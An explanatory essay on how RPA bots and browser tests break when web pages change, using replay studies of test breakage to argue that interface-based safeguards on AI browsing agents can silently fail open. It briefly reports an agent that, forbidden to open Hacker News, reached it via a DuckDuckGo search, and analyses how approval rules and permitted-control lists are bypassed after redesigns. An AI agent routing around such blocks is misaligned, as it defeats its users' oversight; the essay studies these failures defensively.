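# How RPA bots and browser tests break when interfaces change, and what this implies for AI agent safeguards

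## How bots and browser tests find things on a screen

Software bots and automated browser tests are scripts that operate a program through its interface, much as a person does, by finding fields to type into and buttons to click. Companies use bots to do routine office work, and software teams use tests to check that their applications still function. Both have to find the right thing on the screen, and they tend to stop working when somebody changes the screen. For about two decades, researchers and firms have recorded how this happens.

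That record is now relevant to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user. Many agents work in an ordinary browser. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agent receives a screenshot of the page, its underlying code, or both, and responds with clicks and keystrokes. The same click command may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer, and *SPIDES* (2026) adds the case of a click that places an order. So anyone who wants an agent to ask before it buys something needs a way to tell the purchase button from all the others. One way is to recognize the button by its label or its place on the page, but such a check can fail when either changes, just as bots and browser tests do.

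### The page as a tree

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, a text in which tags mark out the elements of the page. Here is a small login form, adapted from one in Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-Replay vs. Programmable Web Testing*, with a button where theirs had a link:

```html
<form action="/home" method="post">
  <label>Username <input type="text" id="UID"></label>
  <label>Password <input type="password" id="PW"></label>
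  <button id="login">Log in</button>
</form>
```

The browser turns this text into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. The form is a node with three children: two labels, each with an input field inside it, and the button. An element can have attributes, such as the `id` values above, and contain text that visitors see. Most scripts search this tree rather than the picture on the screen. Two pages can therefore look identical to a visitor but have completely different trees. A designer who wraps the form in another container to move it slightly left changes the tree.

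The browser then builds the accessibility tree, a simpler tree derived from the DOM, for screen readers and other assistive technology. Each entry has a name, a description, a role and a state, according to MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree*. The login button would have the role "button", the name "Log in" and the state "focusable", like the "Post Comment" button in the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree*. AI agents also read this tree. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) treats it as the natural text version of a screen that mixes web pages with desktop programs, but warns that it is incomplete. Web developers can use accessibility attributes to remove an element from the tree or attach it to a different parent, and some visible regions appear only as empty placeholders.

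### Four ways to find one button

A script finds an element using an expression called a locator, or a selector in RPA products. *Visual Web Test Repair* (Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah, 2018) defines a locator as a function that takes the current state of the DOM and returns an element. The function returns whatever matches the expression at that moment, regardless of its purpose, so after a redesign it may return nothing (non-selection) or a different element (mis-selection).

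The login button can have many locators. Four of them, in the notation of the browser automation framework Playwright, are:

```js
page.locator('#login')                            // by id
page.getByText('Log in')                          // by visible text
page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Log in' })      // by role and name
page.locator('xpath=/html/body/form/button[1]')   // by position
```

The id locator works as long as the site's developers do not change the id. The developers of Selenium WebDriver, an older framework, say that searching by id is its most effective strategy, so Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues (2014) used ids wherever they could in *Visual vs. DOM-based Web Locators*. The text locator does not depend on ids or the shape of the tree, but it stops matching when somebody rewords the button from "Log in" to "Submit". The role locator looks for an element that acts as a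 button and has the name "Log in". It would still match if the developers replaced the `button` tag with an `input` tag of the submit type, because both have the same role, but it also depends on the wording.

The last line is in XPath, a language for describing paths through a tree. It starts at the root of the page, goes through the body to the form, and selects the first button there. The designer's extra container alone breaks this path. *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, 2016) distinguishes attribute-based locators, which use ids, names or text, from structure-based ones, which use an element's place in the tree or its number in a series.

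A label does not always identify a single element. Playwright's *Other locators* gives the example of a page with three buttons that all read "Buy". A text search finds all three, so to click the third, the script has to select it by position, which makes it depend on the order of the page again. If a script tries to click using a locator that matches several elements, Playwright raises an error instead of choosing one.

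Playwright's *Best Practices* recommends finding elements by what users can see, such as roles and labels, because the DOM can easily change. This is sensible, but it assumes that the page's owners will leave those parts alone, and wording changes too. Teams that control the page can also add a test hook, an attribute that exists only so that scripts can find the element.

### Tests and bots

An end-to-end test drives a whole application through its interface to check that it works. It locates elements, acts on them, and ends with an assertion, which states what the result should be. Hammoudi describes each step of a recorded test as a triple of action, locator and value, such as *type*, *id=UID*, *John.Doe*. In an example from Leotta and colleagues, the script enters John.Doe's name and password, clicks the login control, and reads the user name in the corner of the home page. Its final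 line asserts that this name is "John.Doe". A companion test enters a user who does not exist and asserts that the page shows "Guest". Without assertions, the scripts would show only that somebody could click through the pages. The assertion also needs a locator, because the script has to find the user name before checking it.

An RPA (robotic process automation) bot is a script that does office work by operating programs through their screens. *How to conduct successful business process automation projects?*, by Schlegel, Rosenberg and colleagues, found no agreed definition of RPA in the literature. Of the definitions it collects, the one that fits best here is by van der Aalst and co-authors, which describes RPA as an umbrella term for tools that work on the interface of other computer systems as a human would. Some definitions also include scripts that connect to a program through an API,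 an interface meant for other programs. A bot that uses only APIs has no screen locators to break. Companies mostly automate through the screen when they have no better option, for example with an old system that would cost too much to reprogram.

Tests and bots use much the same technique in different circumstances. A test usually runs against the team's own application, on prepared data. Hammoudi, for instance, filled each application's database with initial data before testing it. If a test goes wrong, the people who changed the page can often repair the script themselves, or sit near someone who can. A bot often works on live records in a program that belongs to another department or company. Its owners may learn of an interface update only when the bot runs into an error, and if it clicks the wrong thing, it alters a real order or customer file. As a rule, a test ends in an assertion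 that checks the result. Careful bot authors write similar checks, but a bot can run without them.

### Breakage, failure and flakiness

When the login test reports an error, the fault may lie in the application, in the script, or in neither. If a user types the right password and the home page still shows "Guest", the application has a bug and the test has found it. This is a genuine test failure. If a developer instead renames the password field from `PW` to `PWD`, an example from Leotta and colleagues, users can still log in, but the script cannot find the field. This is a breakage, meaning that the script has stopped working because the interface changed, although the application has no fault. Stocco and colleagues distinguish the two by who has to act. The developer must correct the application after a failure, and the tester must correct the test after a breakage.

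Changes to how a site works, as well as how it looks, can break a script. If the site adds a security question between the login page and the home page, the old script gets stuck on a page it wasn't written to handle, even though the new page works as intended. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) calls such changes logical, and changes to layout or naming structural. It reserves the term "locator break" for cases where the old locator can no longer identify its element. Hammoudi uses a broader definition of breakage that includes problems with input values, pop-up boxes and session times, so two studies that both report "breakages" may have counted different kinds of events.

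A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (2026) gives an example from the Firefox browser for iPhones, in which a test tapped a control once and then checked the next screen. On some runs the tap did not take effect, so the screen never advanced and the test failed. The same test passed on a slightly slower run. The developers responded by letting the script retry the tap a limited number of times. The cause can also be external. One of the browser tests in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) failed because a price feed was slow.

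These categories can be hard to tell apart when an error message arrives. If a script cannot find a button, a developer may have renamed it, a bug may have removed it, or the page may not have finished loading.

### From screen scraping to Playwright

Schlegel and colleagues trace RPA back to macros and to screen scraping, the extraction of data from what a program displays. RPA products were in use by 2010, although the name entered the literature only around 2013. In testing, record-and-replay tools let a tester perform a task once and then repeated the recorded steps. The earliest of these stored screen coordinates, a method that Leotta and colleagues already called obsolete in 2014 because the resulting tests were so fragile. A second generation searched the DOM. The best known of these tools is Selenium, which offers a recorder and WebDriver, a library for tests that programmers write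 by hand. A third generation, including Sikuli, recognized images of buttons. Cypress and Playwright are newer testing frameworks. Cypress runs inside the browser next to the application, Playwright controls specially adapted browsers, and both have built-in ways to search by visible text. Santos de Moura and colleagues started from a collection of 472 open-source web projects with interface tests, of which 374 used Cypress or Playwright. Yet most techniques for sturdier or self-repairing locators come from work on Selenium, so applying the older evidence to current tools requires some care. That evidence is still relevant to AI agents because the software that passes an agent's clicks to the browser is often Playwright or a similar framework, as Meng and colleagues note.

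### Safeguards that depend on the interface

An interface-dependent safeguard is a check on an AI agent that works only if it recognizes particular pages, elements or labels. It depends on locators, or something that does the same job, staying correct.

One form of safeguard requires approval before the agent uses a listed button. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents such a system, in which a configuration file for each web page ties locators to permissions. On Outlook's calendar page, for example, an element containing the word "Save" requires permission to write. Until the user grants it, the software covers the button so that the agent cannot use it, and in one mode the agent then asks the user for permission. Elements that match no entry in the file require no permission, so if Microsoft changed "Save" to "Done", the entry would no longer match the button and the agent could click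 it freely. A safeguard *fails open* if it lets actions through when it breaks.

Sharma and Grossman wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's involvement. They call such third-party files fragile and consider the upkeep of these mappings the most significant practical limitation of their system. They also report that many sites randomize ids and class names to hinder data scraping. They chose labels and other stable attributes where they could, but their published Outlook file still relies in places on the class name `ZlutZ`, which looks very much like a machine-generated name.

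The other form lists what the agent may use and blocks everything else. Seip and colleagues start with the whole screen masked, so that the agent's planning model doesn't see text that strangers may have written to mislead it. Rules for each type of page, applied to the accessibility tree, uncover the regions that the site's operator controls, and the system blocks clicks anywhere else. If a redesign leaves a rule with nothing to match, the region stays masked. The safeguard then *fails closed*, meaning that the agent may be unable to finish its task but nothing dangerous gets through. But a rule that matched the wrong region would uncover it. Seip and colleagues keep the rules for different page types separate because merging them can cause leaks.

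Some safeguards do not rely on the interface. Meng and colleagues check the requests that the browser sends to a website's server, because adding a login key to a GitLab account produces a recognizable request whichever button triggers it. They argue that rules about clicks are brittle, and their example is a rule that permits clicks at one pair of screen coordinates. Testers abandoned coordinates long ago, so the example is weaker evidence against rules that use labels, roles or ids. But checking requests requires a list of which request performs which action, and they expect each website's developers or security team to supply it.

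## What happens when a locator no longer fits the page

After a redesign, a locator from the old page still runs, and Stocco and colleagues set out formally what it can return. Call the old page's DOM *D*, the new page's DOM *D′*, and the element that the author wanted *e*. On the old page the locator *l* returned the right element, so *l*(*D*) = {*e*}. On the new page it can miss in two ways:

- non-selection: *l*(*D′*) = ∅, so the script gets nothing;
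- mis-selection: *l*(*D′*) = {*e′*} with *e′* ≠ *e*, so the script gets some other element.

When a locator finds no element (non-selection), the repair depends on where the target element *e* has gone. If *e* is still on the page, the tester looks for another locator that returns it. If it has moved to a neighbouring page, the old locator may still work, and the script only needs a step that opens that page. If *e* isn't on any neighbouring page, the tester deletes the step that used it.

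The notation assumes somebody has decided that the old button and the new one, which are nodes in two different trees, are "the same" button. Stocco and colleagues count a login control as the same element even though its tag changed and it lost an attribute, because a visitor still sees a "Login" button in the same place. A locator can't judge sameness this way because it matches an id, a text or a position. When it returns the wrong element, the result looks the same as a success. Detecting the error requires a second description of the target. Vista, the repair tool by Stocco and colleagues, stores a picture of each element, compares what the locator returns with what the picture matches, and prompts the tester when the two disagree.

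Positional locators are prone to selecting the wrong element when a page changes. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (2025) describes a selector on a real site that picked the link in the second item of the top bar. On the old site, that link called a phone number. After a redesign, the same selector returned the "Support" button. Locators that rely on attributes can fail in the same way. Hammoudi describes two elements that share an attribute value. If a developer removes the value from one of them, the locator selects the other.

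### One test, three breakages

AddressBook is an open-source web application for storing contacts. *Vista* (Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah, 2018) follows one of its tests from version 6.2.12 to version 7.0.0. The test logs in, clicks "add new", and types a first name, a last name and a company.

The test first stops at the login button. Its locator looks for an `input` tag with the value "Login", which the developers have replaced with a `button` tag. After the tester fixes this, the test clicks "add new" and stops again, because version 7.0.0 shows an extra page with a "Next" button before the form. The browser framework reports that it cannot find the first-name field, which is misleading because the field's locator is correct and the script is only missing a click on "Next".

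With that click in place, the test reaches the form and fills in both names correctly. It then looks for the company field with `//input[5]`, which selects the fifth input field in the series. In the new version, the fifth field is "Nickname" and the seventh is "Company". The test types the company into the nickname field, and no error appears.

Hammoudi classifies breakages by when they become apparent. A direct breakage stops the script at the line that needs repair, as with the login button. A propagated breakage stops it at a later line. A silent breakage never stops it, so someone has to watch the run or inspect the results to notice. The nickname error can be propagated or silent, depending on the rest of the script. If the test goes on to save the contact, open it and assert the company's name, the assertion fails and the breakage is propagated. If the script ends with the company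 field, as the printed example does, the run passes with the company's name in the wrong field.

Propagated breakages can be confusing to trace. Hammoudi gives the example of a car registration form from which a developer removes the name field. A positional locator then selects "Female" instead of "Male", but the test continues. It fails only when it checks for a missing-name warning that the page no longer shows. The error message points to the warning, so the tester has to work backwards to the radio button.

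For a tester, then, non-selection is the better kind of breakage, because the script stops, usually at or near the problem, and nobody mistakes the result for a pass. It was also by far the more common kind in the test suites that Stocco and colleagues examined, where they observed no silent breakages.

### One renamed button

The testing papers stop at tests. The next steps, from tests to safeguards for AI agents, are inference, and the shop in them is invented. Its developers change the purchase button like this:

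```html
<!-- before -->
<button id="place-order">Buy now</button>

<!-- after -->
<button id="checkout-submit">Complete purchase</button>
```

The button stays in the same place and does the same thing, but a locator that uses the old id or the old text now returns nothing. This is a non-selection with the element still on the page. Suppose four pieces of software had relied on `#place-order`.

The shop's own end-to-end test looks for the button until it times out, then stops with an error. Someone on the team opens the page, sees the new button and corrects the locator. Until then, the checkout goes untested, but the test has done no damage.

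An RPA bot that reorders printer paper for an office stops at the same point, and the order does not go out. The bot's owner learns of the failure from the error report, or somebody asks why the office has run out of paper.

Before each click by a shopping agent, safeguard software compares the agent's target with whatever the locator `#place-order` returns, and asks the user for approval if they match. The locator no longer fits the page and returns nothing, so no target can match. The agent clicks "Complete purchase" without approval, and the shop charges the user's card. The software logs no error, because clicks that match no entry in its list are routine.

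A stricter agent is allowed to click only the controls on a list, which includes the search box, the basket and `#place-order`. The new button matches no entry, so the software blocks the click. The user comes back to a full basket and no order, and has a reason to find out what happened. If the agent's owner had deliberately left the purchase button off the list, the agent would be unable to buy anything before or after the renaming.

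The outcomes are different again if the old locator happens to match another control:

| What uses the locator | It finds nothing | It finds another control |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test | Stops with an error | Uses the wrong control; a later step may fail |
| RPA bot | Stops with an error; no order goes out | Acts on the wrong control in live records |
| Approval rule | Agent buys without asking; no error (fails open) | User gets a request about the wrong control; agent buys without asking (fails open) |
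| List of permitted controls | Agent cannot buy (fails closed) | Agent may use a control that nobody meant to permit (fails open) |

As the middle column shows, when a locator selects nothing, a test or bot fails visibly and fairly harmlessly, but an approval rule fails silently and gives no protection at all. The testing literature may suggest that broken locators are mostly easy to notice, which is true for tests but does not extend to this kind of safeguard.

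Mis-selection is bad for everything in the table, but with approval rules it can also produce requests that make a broken safeguard appear to work. Suppose a rule looks for the text "Buy now", and the redesigned page uses those words on a link to an extended warranty. The user gets an approval request whenever the agent tries to click the warranty link, while the actual purchases go through without one.

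A list of permitted controls can also fail when the page changes. It fails closed if a locator matches nothing, but it can fail open if a locator matches the wrong control. For example, the list's owner may have permitted the first button in the checkout form because that button applied a voucher. If "Complete purchase" later becomes the first button, the agent is allowed to click it.

### Commands and conditions

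The reason for the reversal lies in what each program does with an empty result:

```text
test or bot      click l(D)                           empty: error
approval rule    if target in l(D): ask, else: click  empty: click
permitted list   if target in l(D): click, else: block  empty: block
```

A test or bot uses a locator to find an element it has to act on, such as a button to click, so the framework raises an error when nothing on the page matches. A safeguard uses a locator to check a condition, such as whether a button is the purchase button. When nothing matches, the check returns "no" instead of an error, and the software does whatever its author chose for that case.

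An approval rule can't treat every empty locator result as an error, because the purchase button is correctly absent from the home page, the search results and most other pages of the shop. A test can raise an error because its author knows that the button has to be there at, say, line 12, but an approval rule runs beside an agent that could be on any page, so there is no fixed step at which the button must be present.

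Tests contain conditions too, and these also fail silently. For example, a test might check that the page shows no error message. If a developer renames the element that holds error messages, the locator finds nothing and the test passes even when an error has occurred. Whether a broken locator fails visibly or silently therefore depends on whether it is used in a command or a condition, and safeguards consist mostly of conditions.

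*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) has a similar but more general result. It models a gate that allows, blocks or replaces each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. The gate decides using a fixed set of yes-or-no facts about the action, and its guarantees hold only relative to those facts. In the shop, the approval rule checks only whether the target matches `#place-order`, not whether the click spends money. Before the redesign, the rule worked because both questions had the same answer.

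Ray also shows why blocking is a safe default for any policy that forbids certain outcomes. A blocked action has no outside effect, so it cannot add a violation. Blocking can still cause false alarms, where the gate stops something harmless, and Ray separates these from misses, where the gate lets a violation through. After the redesign, the approval rule misses every purchase in this shop and raises no false alarms, so anyone who judged it by complaints would think it had improved. The list of permitted controls misses nothing but blocks every legitimate purchase. Ray's examples are calls that include the details of the action, such as a money transfer with its recipient and amount. Clicks carry much less information, so a gate on clicks has to recognize the action before it can apply any policy, and here it fails to recognize the purchase.

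### The agent still finds the button

A test clicks a button through its locator, so when the locator matches nothing, the test can't click. This is mainly why a failed match is harmless. An agent that reads the page by meaning doesn't need `#place-order`. It looks for the control that completes the purchase, so it can still click the button after the locator breaks. Changing the label from "Buy now" to "Complete purchase" would, if anything, make the button's purpose clearer to the agent.

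*Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) contrasts a test's fixed selector, `#submit-btn`, with the instruction to "click the primary action button in the checkout form". It reports that its system recovered from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a fixed script. *WebTestPilot* (2026), another testing agent, can store an action for reuse and consult its language model again only when the page has changed meaningfully. An agent like this would re-examine the redesigned checkout and click the button, but the approval rule next to it would not adapt to the new page.

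The chance that the agent buys without asking on a redesigned page is therefore a product:

P(unapproved purchase) = P(rule misses) × P(agent finds the button | rule misses)

If the agent also depended on `#place-order`, the second factor would be zero and the broken rule would do no harm. For an agent that copes well with redesigns, that factor is close to one. An out-of-date approval rule therefore becomes more dangerous as agents get better at handling unfamiliar pages.

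*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) studies procedures that web agents learn and store, and finds a close parallel with recorded tests, which break mostly because locators and page structure change while the function stays the same. It adapts the part of the agent that carries out the procedures and leaves the stored procedures unchanged. This helps the agent finish its task but does not help a safeguard that stores its own locators.

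*SkillShift-Bench* also raises a problem that the definitions of non-selection and mis-selection leave out. An agent chooses a stored procedure while it runs, so it may use one that still works in a situation where it no longer applies. Similarly, if the shop kept the button's id and label but made it start a monthly subscription, the locator would still return the right element and nothing would count as a breakage. The approval rule would still trigger a request, but the request might describe a one-off purchase. The list of permitted controls would allow the click.

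One remedy is to have a language model judge by meaning whether a click is a purchase. That would probably still work after this renaming. But it would replace a rule that gives a definite answer with a model that is sometimes wrong, and text on the page could mislead the model.

### Where the argument gives way

Tests and bots don't always stop when a locator finds nothing. A bot's author can tell it to carry on after an error, or write the step as "if the button is there, click it". The paper-ordering bot would then find no button, mark the order as done and move on to the next one. This is a silent breakage caused by non-selection, and it happens because the author made the click optional.

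The claim about safeguards also depends on their design. An approval rule can first check that the page is the one it was written for, for example by comparing the checkout's structure with a stored copy, and block every click if the check fails. The rule then fails closed when the button is renamed, but harmless redesigns also stop the agent. A less restrictive version applies only to pages whose address contains `/checkout` and raises an error if the purchase button is missing there. This gives the rule a check similar to line 12 of the test, but it relies on the shop's addresses staying the same.

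Failing closed is useful only if somebody notices, and a blocked agent may try another route. Meng and colleagues tried to keep an agent away from the website Hacker News by forbidding it to open the address directly. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. A list of permitted controls leaves fewer ways around a block than a single prohibition does. But if two listed controls lead to a purchase and the software blocks one, the agent may use the other, and its user will see nothing unusual. Ray sets such effects aside when arguing for blocking, and treats them separately as cases where a block changes what the agent tries next.

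A second check behind the interface can make the reversal irrelevant. The user's bank might require confirmation for each payment, whatever the button's name. Meng and colleagues check the requests that the browser sends. In their Amazon example, placing an order sends a request to an address ending in `place-order`, and relabeling the button would not change that address. They also wrote 12 scripts that acted as a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, each trying to do something the user's task did not call for, and their software blocked all 12. Those trials used no redesigned pages, so the argument that the check would still work after a redesign rests on the fact that the software does not interpret clicks.

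Even this system uses a locator. To enforce a rule such as "only orders of up to 50 dollars", the software needs the order total, which on Amazon appears only in the page. Meng and colleagues read it with a selector that takes the fourth item in the order summary. If Amazon added a gift-wrapping line above the total, the fourth item could become the tax, and the safeguard might repeat the "Nickname" error by passing a 400-dollar order as a 30-dollar one. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that such selectors may need updating when the page changes, and recommend that the site's developers mark the total with a stable attribute, which is in effect a test hook.

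Some failures in their system also block the agent, while others let it act. The system blocks requests to unrelated websites by default, and grants no access if the user's instructions are too vague. But if the list that connects requests to actions is incomplete or wrong, the agent can act without restriction, as it could without the system. When a selector finds no total, whether the order is blocked can depend on how the code stores the missing value. In JavaScript, the language of their comparison function, `undefined` fails the test "at most 50", which would block the order, while `null` counts as zero and passes.

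## Old tests replayed on newer versions of websites

Researchers can measure how often interface changes break scripts by writing tests for an old version of an application and running them on later versions. When a test stops, they find and record the cause, repair the test and let it continue, because it may break again a few lines later. They then run the repaired tests on the next version. Without the repairs, a test that broke at the login page in version 2 would never get past that page in any later version, and the researchers would miss everything that changed behind it.

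### Eight open-source applications

Hammoudi followed this procedure with 453 versions of eight open-source web applications. They include AddressBook, the contact manager from the "Nickname" example, and two content management systems, Joomla and PHPFusion. None came with usable recorded tests, so she made her own in Selenium IDE, Selenium's recorder. She recorded tests until they covered every input field and clickable item at least once, and she added more when a new version introduced new functions. By the final versions she had 359 tests. She repaired the tests for each version before inspecting the next, so she could not tailor her repairs to later changes.

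The replays produced 1,065 breakages, a total that also appears in Hammoudi's paper from the same year with Gregg Rothermel and Paolo Tonella.

| Cause | Breakages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The element's attribute (id, name, class and so on) is missing or different | 474 | 44.5% |
| The path through the page no longer leads to the element | 131 | 12.3% |
| The element's number in a series has changed | 116 | 10.9% |
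| The element's text is missing or different | 63 | 5.9% |
| A drop-down list no longer offers the option | 73 | 6.9% |
| The page requires an extra value or action | 54 | 5.1% |
| A pop-up box appears, or no longer appears | 53 | 5.0% |
| The page reloads when it did not before, or the reverse | 38 | 3.6% |
| The site logs idle users out sooner or later than before | 28 | 2.6% |
| An assertion expects the old value | 20 | 1.9% |
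| A form rejects input that it used to accept | 15 | 1.4% |

The first four rows are locator problems, which make up 73.6% of the total. Hammoudi drew up the categories from 722 breakages in five of the applications. She then ran the procedure on the other three, and all 343 new breakages fitted the existing categories.

Many of the attribute breakages came from simple renamings, such as a change from `submitbutton` to `SubmitButton`. In PHPFusion, the id `user_name` became `AdminUsername` between versions 7.00.06 and 7.00.07, and the test could no longer find the text field. Ids that developers had written by hand account for 56 of the 474 attribute breakages, and ids that software had generated account for 86, if one adds up the counts for each application. (The thesis misprints the second total as 56.)

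In a 2016 blog review of Hammoudi's study, Adrian Colyer suspected that attributes are among the sturdier locators, even though they accounted for 44.5% of breakages. He pointed out that nobody knows how often the tests used each type of locator, so this share doesn't show that attributes are poor locators. If nine locators in ten relied on attributes, 44.5% of breakages would be a good record.

The totals also depend on what counts as one breakage. Hammoudi counted every separate cause, even within a single locator. Her example is `//span[@name="pass-info"]/div/button[0]`, which relies on a name, a path and an index. If a developer renames the span, removes the `div` and moves the button, she counts three breakages, although a tester could fix all three with one new locator. The number of repairs was therefore probably somewhat lower than 1,065.

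Hammoudi's appendix lists the breakages for each pair of consecutive versions. In PHPFusion, every one of the 48 updates broke something, but none caused more than eight breakages in a suite that grew to 47 tests. In AddressBook, 20 of the 78 updates broke nothing, and the worst caused six breakages. So the breakages in these two applications mostly accumulated a few at a time through ordinary updates, not through a single redesign. Someone who checks an interface-dependent safeguard only after a visible redesign would miss most changes of this kind.

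The eight applications had 445 such updates in total. If each update were tested with the application's final number of tests, there would be about 21,800 test runs and roughly five breakages per hundred runs. Early versions had fewer tests, so the true rate was a little higher.

### The same method with existing tests

Stocco and colleagues used existing tests for four open-source applications, so the researchers' own way of writing tests could not have shaped the result. They counted only locator breakages. Counting each test once per release, they had 2,672 tests, of which 329 (12%) broke at least once on the next release. The broken tests had 733 breakages in total, and about 80% of these tests had more than one. The same tests exposed 94 real bugs, about one for every eight locator breakages.

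The averages hide very large differences between applications. The rates below follow from the published counts:

| Application | Tests, over all releases | Locator breakages | Breakages per 100 tests | Mis-selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddressBook (contacts) | 1,344 | 50 | 4 | 12 |
| Claroline (online courses) | 492 | 165 | 34 | 3 |
| Collabtive (project management) | 560 | 218 | 39 | 15 |
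| PPMA (passwords) | 276 | 300 | 109 | 0 |

AddressBook appears in both studies, so their results can be roughly compared. Hammoudi's tests for it had about three locator breakages per hundred runs, close to the four that Stocco and colleagues found with different tests. PPMA's rate was almost thirty times as high as AddressBook's. Breakage seems to depend much more on the application than on who wrote the script, and an average over several applications is a poor forecast for any one website.

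Stocco and colleagues report 695 non-selections and 38 mis-selections among 733 breakages in the text of their paper, but the figures in their results table add up to 703 and 30. Either way, about 95% were non-selections. The share of mis-selections varied by application, from none of 300 breakages in PPMA to 12 of 50 in AddressBook. Mis-selections were also concentrated in particular tests, and one test of AddressBook's search function had seven when the application went from version 4.02 to 4.1.1. A handful of such tests can change the overall result considerably, so "one in twenty" is only a rough estimate of the share of mis-selections.

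In 649 of the 733 cases, the locator found nothing although the element was still on the same page. The element had moved to a neighbouring page in another 33 cases and was gone in only 21. When the element is still on the page, a tester can usually repair the test by writing a new locator. This is the worst case for an approval rule, because the agent can still use the control without triggering the rule, as with the renamed purchase button. Nobody has measured here whether safeguards break the way these tests did. If they do, most broken approval rules would fail open, and most broken lists of permitted controls would fail closed.

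### Breakages that stop nothing

Stocco and colleagues observed no silent breakages, and Hammoudi gives no count of them. This is weak evidence that silent breakages are rare, because both studies started from tests that had stopped. A test with a silent breakage passes, so the researcher carries it over to the next version and has no particular reason to check which elements it used.

Vista, the repair tool by Stocco and colleagues, could have caught some of these cases with its stored pictures, but they ran it only on tests they had already seen break. A locator in one of the other 2,343 tests could therefore have picked the wrong field without anybody noticing.

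*Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* assumes that a test which selects the wrong element will break later, once it has left its intended path. This is plausible for a long test, where a wrong click at line 5 usually leaves the script on a page that lacks whatever line 9 needs. It is less plausible when the wrong element is an optional text field or the mistake comes in the last step. The assumption also doesn't cover assertions that something is absent, which pass when their locator finds nothing.

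Counting silent breakages properly would require checking every element used in a sample of passing tests against the one the test's author meant. Without such a count, 38 is best read as the minimum number of mis-selections in these suites, or 30 if the table is right.

The undercount matters most for lists of permitted controls, which fail open only through mis-selections. The low share of mis-selections is less reassuring for such lists than it looks, because it rests on the weakest part of the evidence. Approval rules are less affected, because the replay method measures non-selections well.

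### 120 live websites

Researchers can install any old version of an open-source application, but commercial websites change without notice and their old versions disappear. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) worked around this by using Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks that people had carried out on 137 popular websites by mid-2023. For each step, the dataset stores the action, the element the person used and a snapshot of the page.

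Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that turned these recordings into Selenium tests. For each element, it listed the locators that would have worked on the snapshot and chose the first available in a fixed order, from ids to the element's absolute position. They modelled the order on Selenium IDE, which also prefers ids, so attributes were probably common among the locators in Hammoudi's recorded tests too, as Colyer assumed in the objection. They left out 17 websites, some because they had closed and others because they blocked automated visitors. For each of the remaining 120, they kept the longest test. These tests booked trips, filtered job listings or filled in long forms, and averaged about 20 lines of code.

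In late 2024, about a year and a half after the recordings, all 120 tests failed. Zhang and colleagues repaired each one step by step until it passed at least twice. About six months later, in early 2025, they ran the repaired tests again, and 98 of the 120 (81.7%) failed.

The table shows the causes of test failures in both runs. A test could have several causes in the first run, because the researchers repaired it and went on to the next problem, while each failed test in the second run has only one.

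| Cause | First run: tests affected, of 120 | Second run: failed tests, of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile or ambiguous locator | 99 | 24 |
| Incidental interface update | 69 | 50 |
| Test data too specific, such as a fixed date | 42 | 5 |
| Steps added to, removed from or changed in the site's workflow | 30 | 12 |
| Selenium could not locate certain kinds of element | 29 | 0 |
| Selenium acted before the element was ready | 26 | 1 |
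| Script did not wait for related parts of the page | 24 | 2 |
| Selenium did not scroll the element fully into view | 17 | 0 |
| Script mishandled a new window or tab | 14 | 0 |
| Unexpected pop-up from the site | 8 | 1 |
| Element inside a shadow DOM, a sealed-off part of the page | 7 | 1 |
| Duplicate elements on the page | 6 | 1 |
| Page embedded within a page | 2 | 0 |
| Advertising or other third-party content | 2 | 1 |

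The first result, 120 failures out of 120, is more striking than the second but weaker evidence that interface changes break scripts. A script breaks, in the sense used here, only if it worked before and the interface then changed. Zhang and colleagues built their tests from snapshots and don't describe running them on the live websites in 2023, so some of the tests may never have worked. For example, Selenium failed to scroll to the "Companion Events" element on the American Kennel Club's site before clicking it, and it could well have failed there in 2023 too. Shortcomings of Selenium contributed to failures in 66 of the 120 tests. A test that books a hotel for a fixed date in 2023 will also stop working eventually, even if the website doesn't change.

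The second run has a proper baseline, because every test had passed at least twice after its repair. It is also less noisy, with only 12 of the 98 failures coming from old test data, timing, pop-ups and the other minor causes. The remaining 86 came from incidental updates, locators or changed workflows, so 72% of the 120 tests broke within about six months for reasons that could also affect a safeguard.

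Incidental interface updates, which Zhang and colleagues define as small page changes that are often side effects of unrelated development work, caused 50 of the 98 failures. This label overlaps with the one for fragile locators. If a developer renames an id, one can blame either the change or the script's reliance on the id. A test could receive both labels in the first run but only one in the second, so the fall in fragile-locator failures from 99 to 24 doesn't show that the repaired locators were much better. Together the two labels cover 74 of the 98 failures, or 76%. That is close to Hammoudi's 73.6% for locators, even though the studies were nine years apart and used very different websites. However, some incidental updates may have broken tests in ways that didn't involve locators.

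These updates often altered attributes that testers tend to trust. Developers changed or removed ids and changed test hooks (`data-testid` attributes). Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of the 50 cases involved hooks, but the finding weakens the common advice to use a hook wherever one exists. A hook is stable only while the people who change the page know that somebody depends on it. The website's own testers can ask developers to keep a hook unchanged, or at least fix their tests on the same day. Zhang and colleagues were outsiders, and so is anyone who writes a safeguard for another company's website, as Sharma and Grossman did for Outlook.

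### Tasks that outlast their scripts

Two other groups wanted up-to-date tasks for testing AI agents, so they checked whether people could still complete the Mind2Web tasks and whether the recorded steps still worked.

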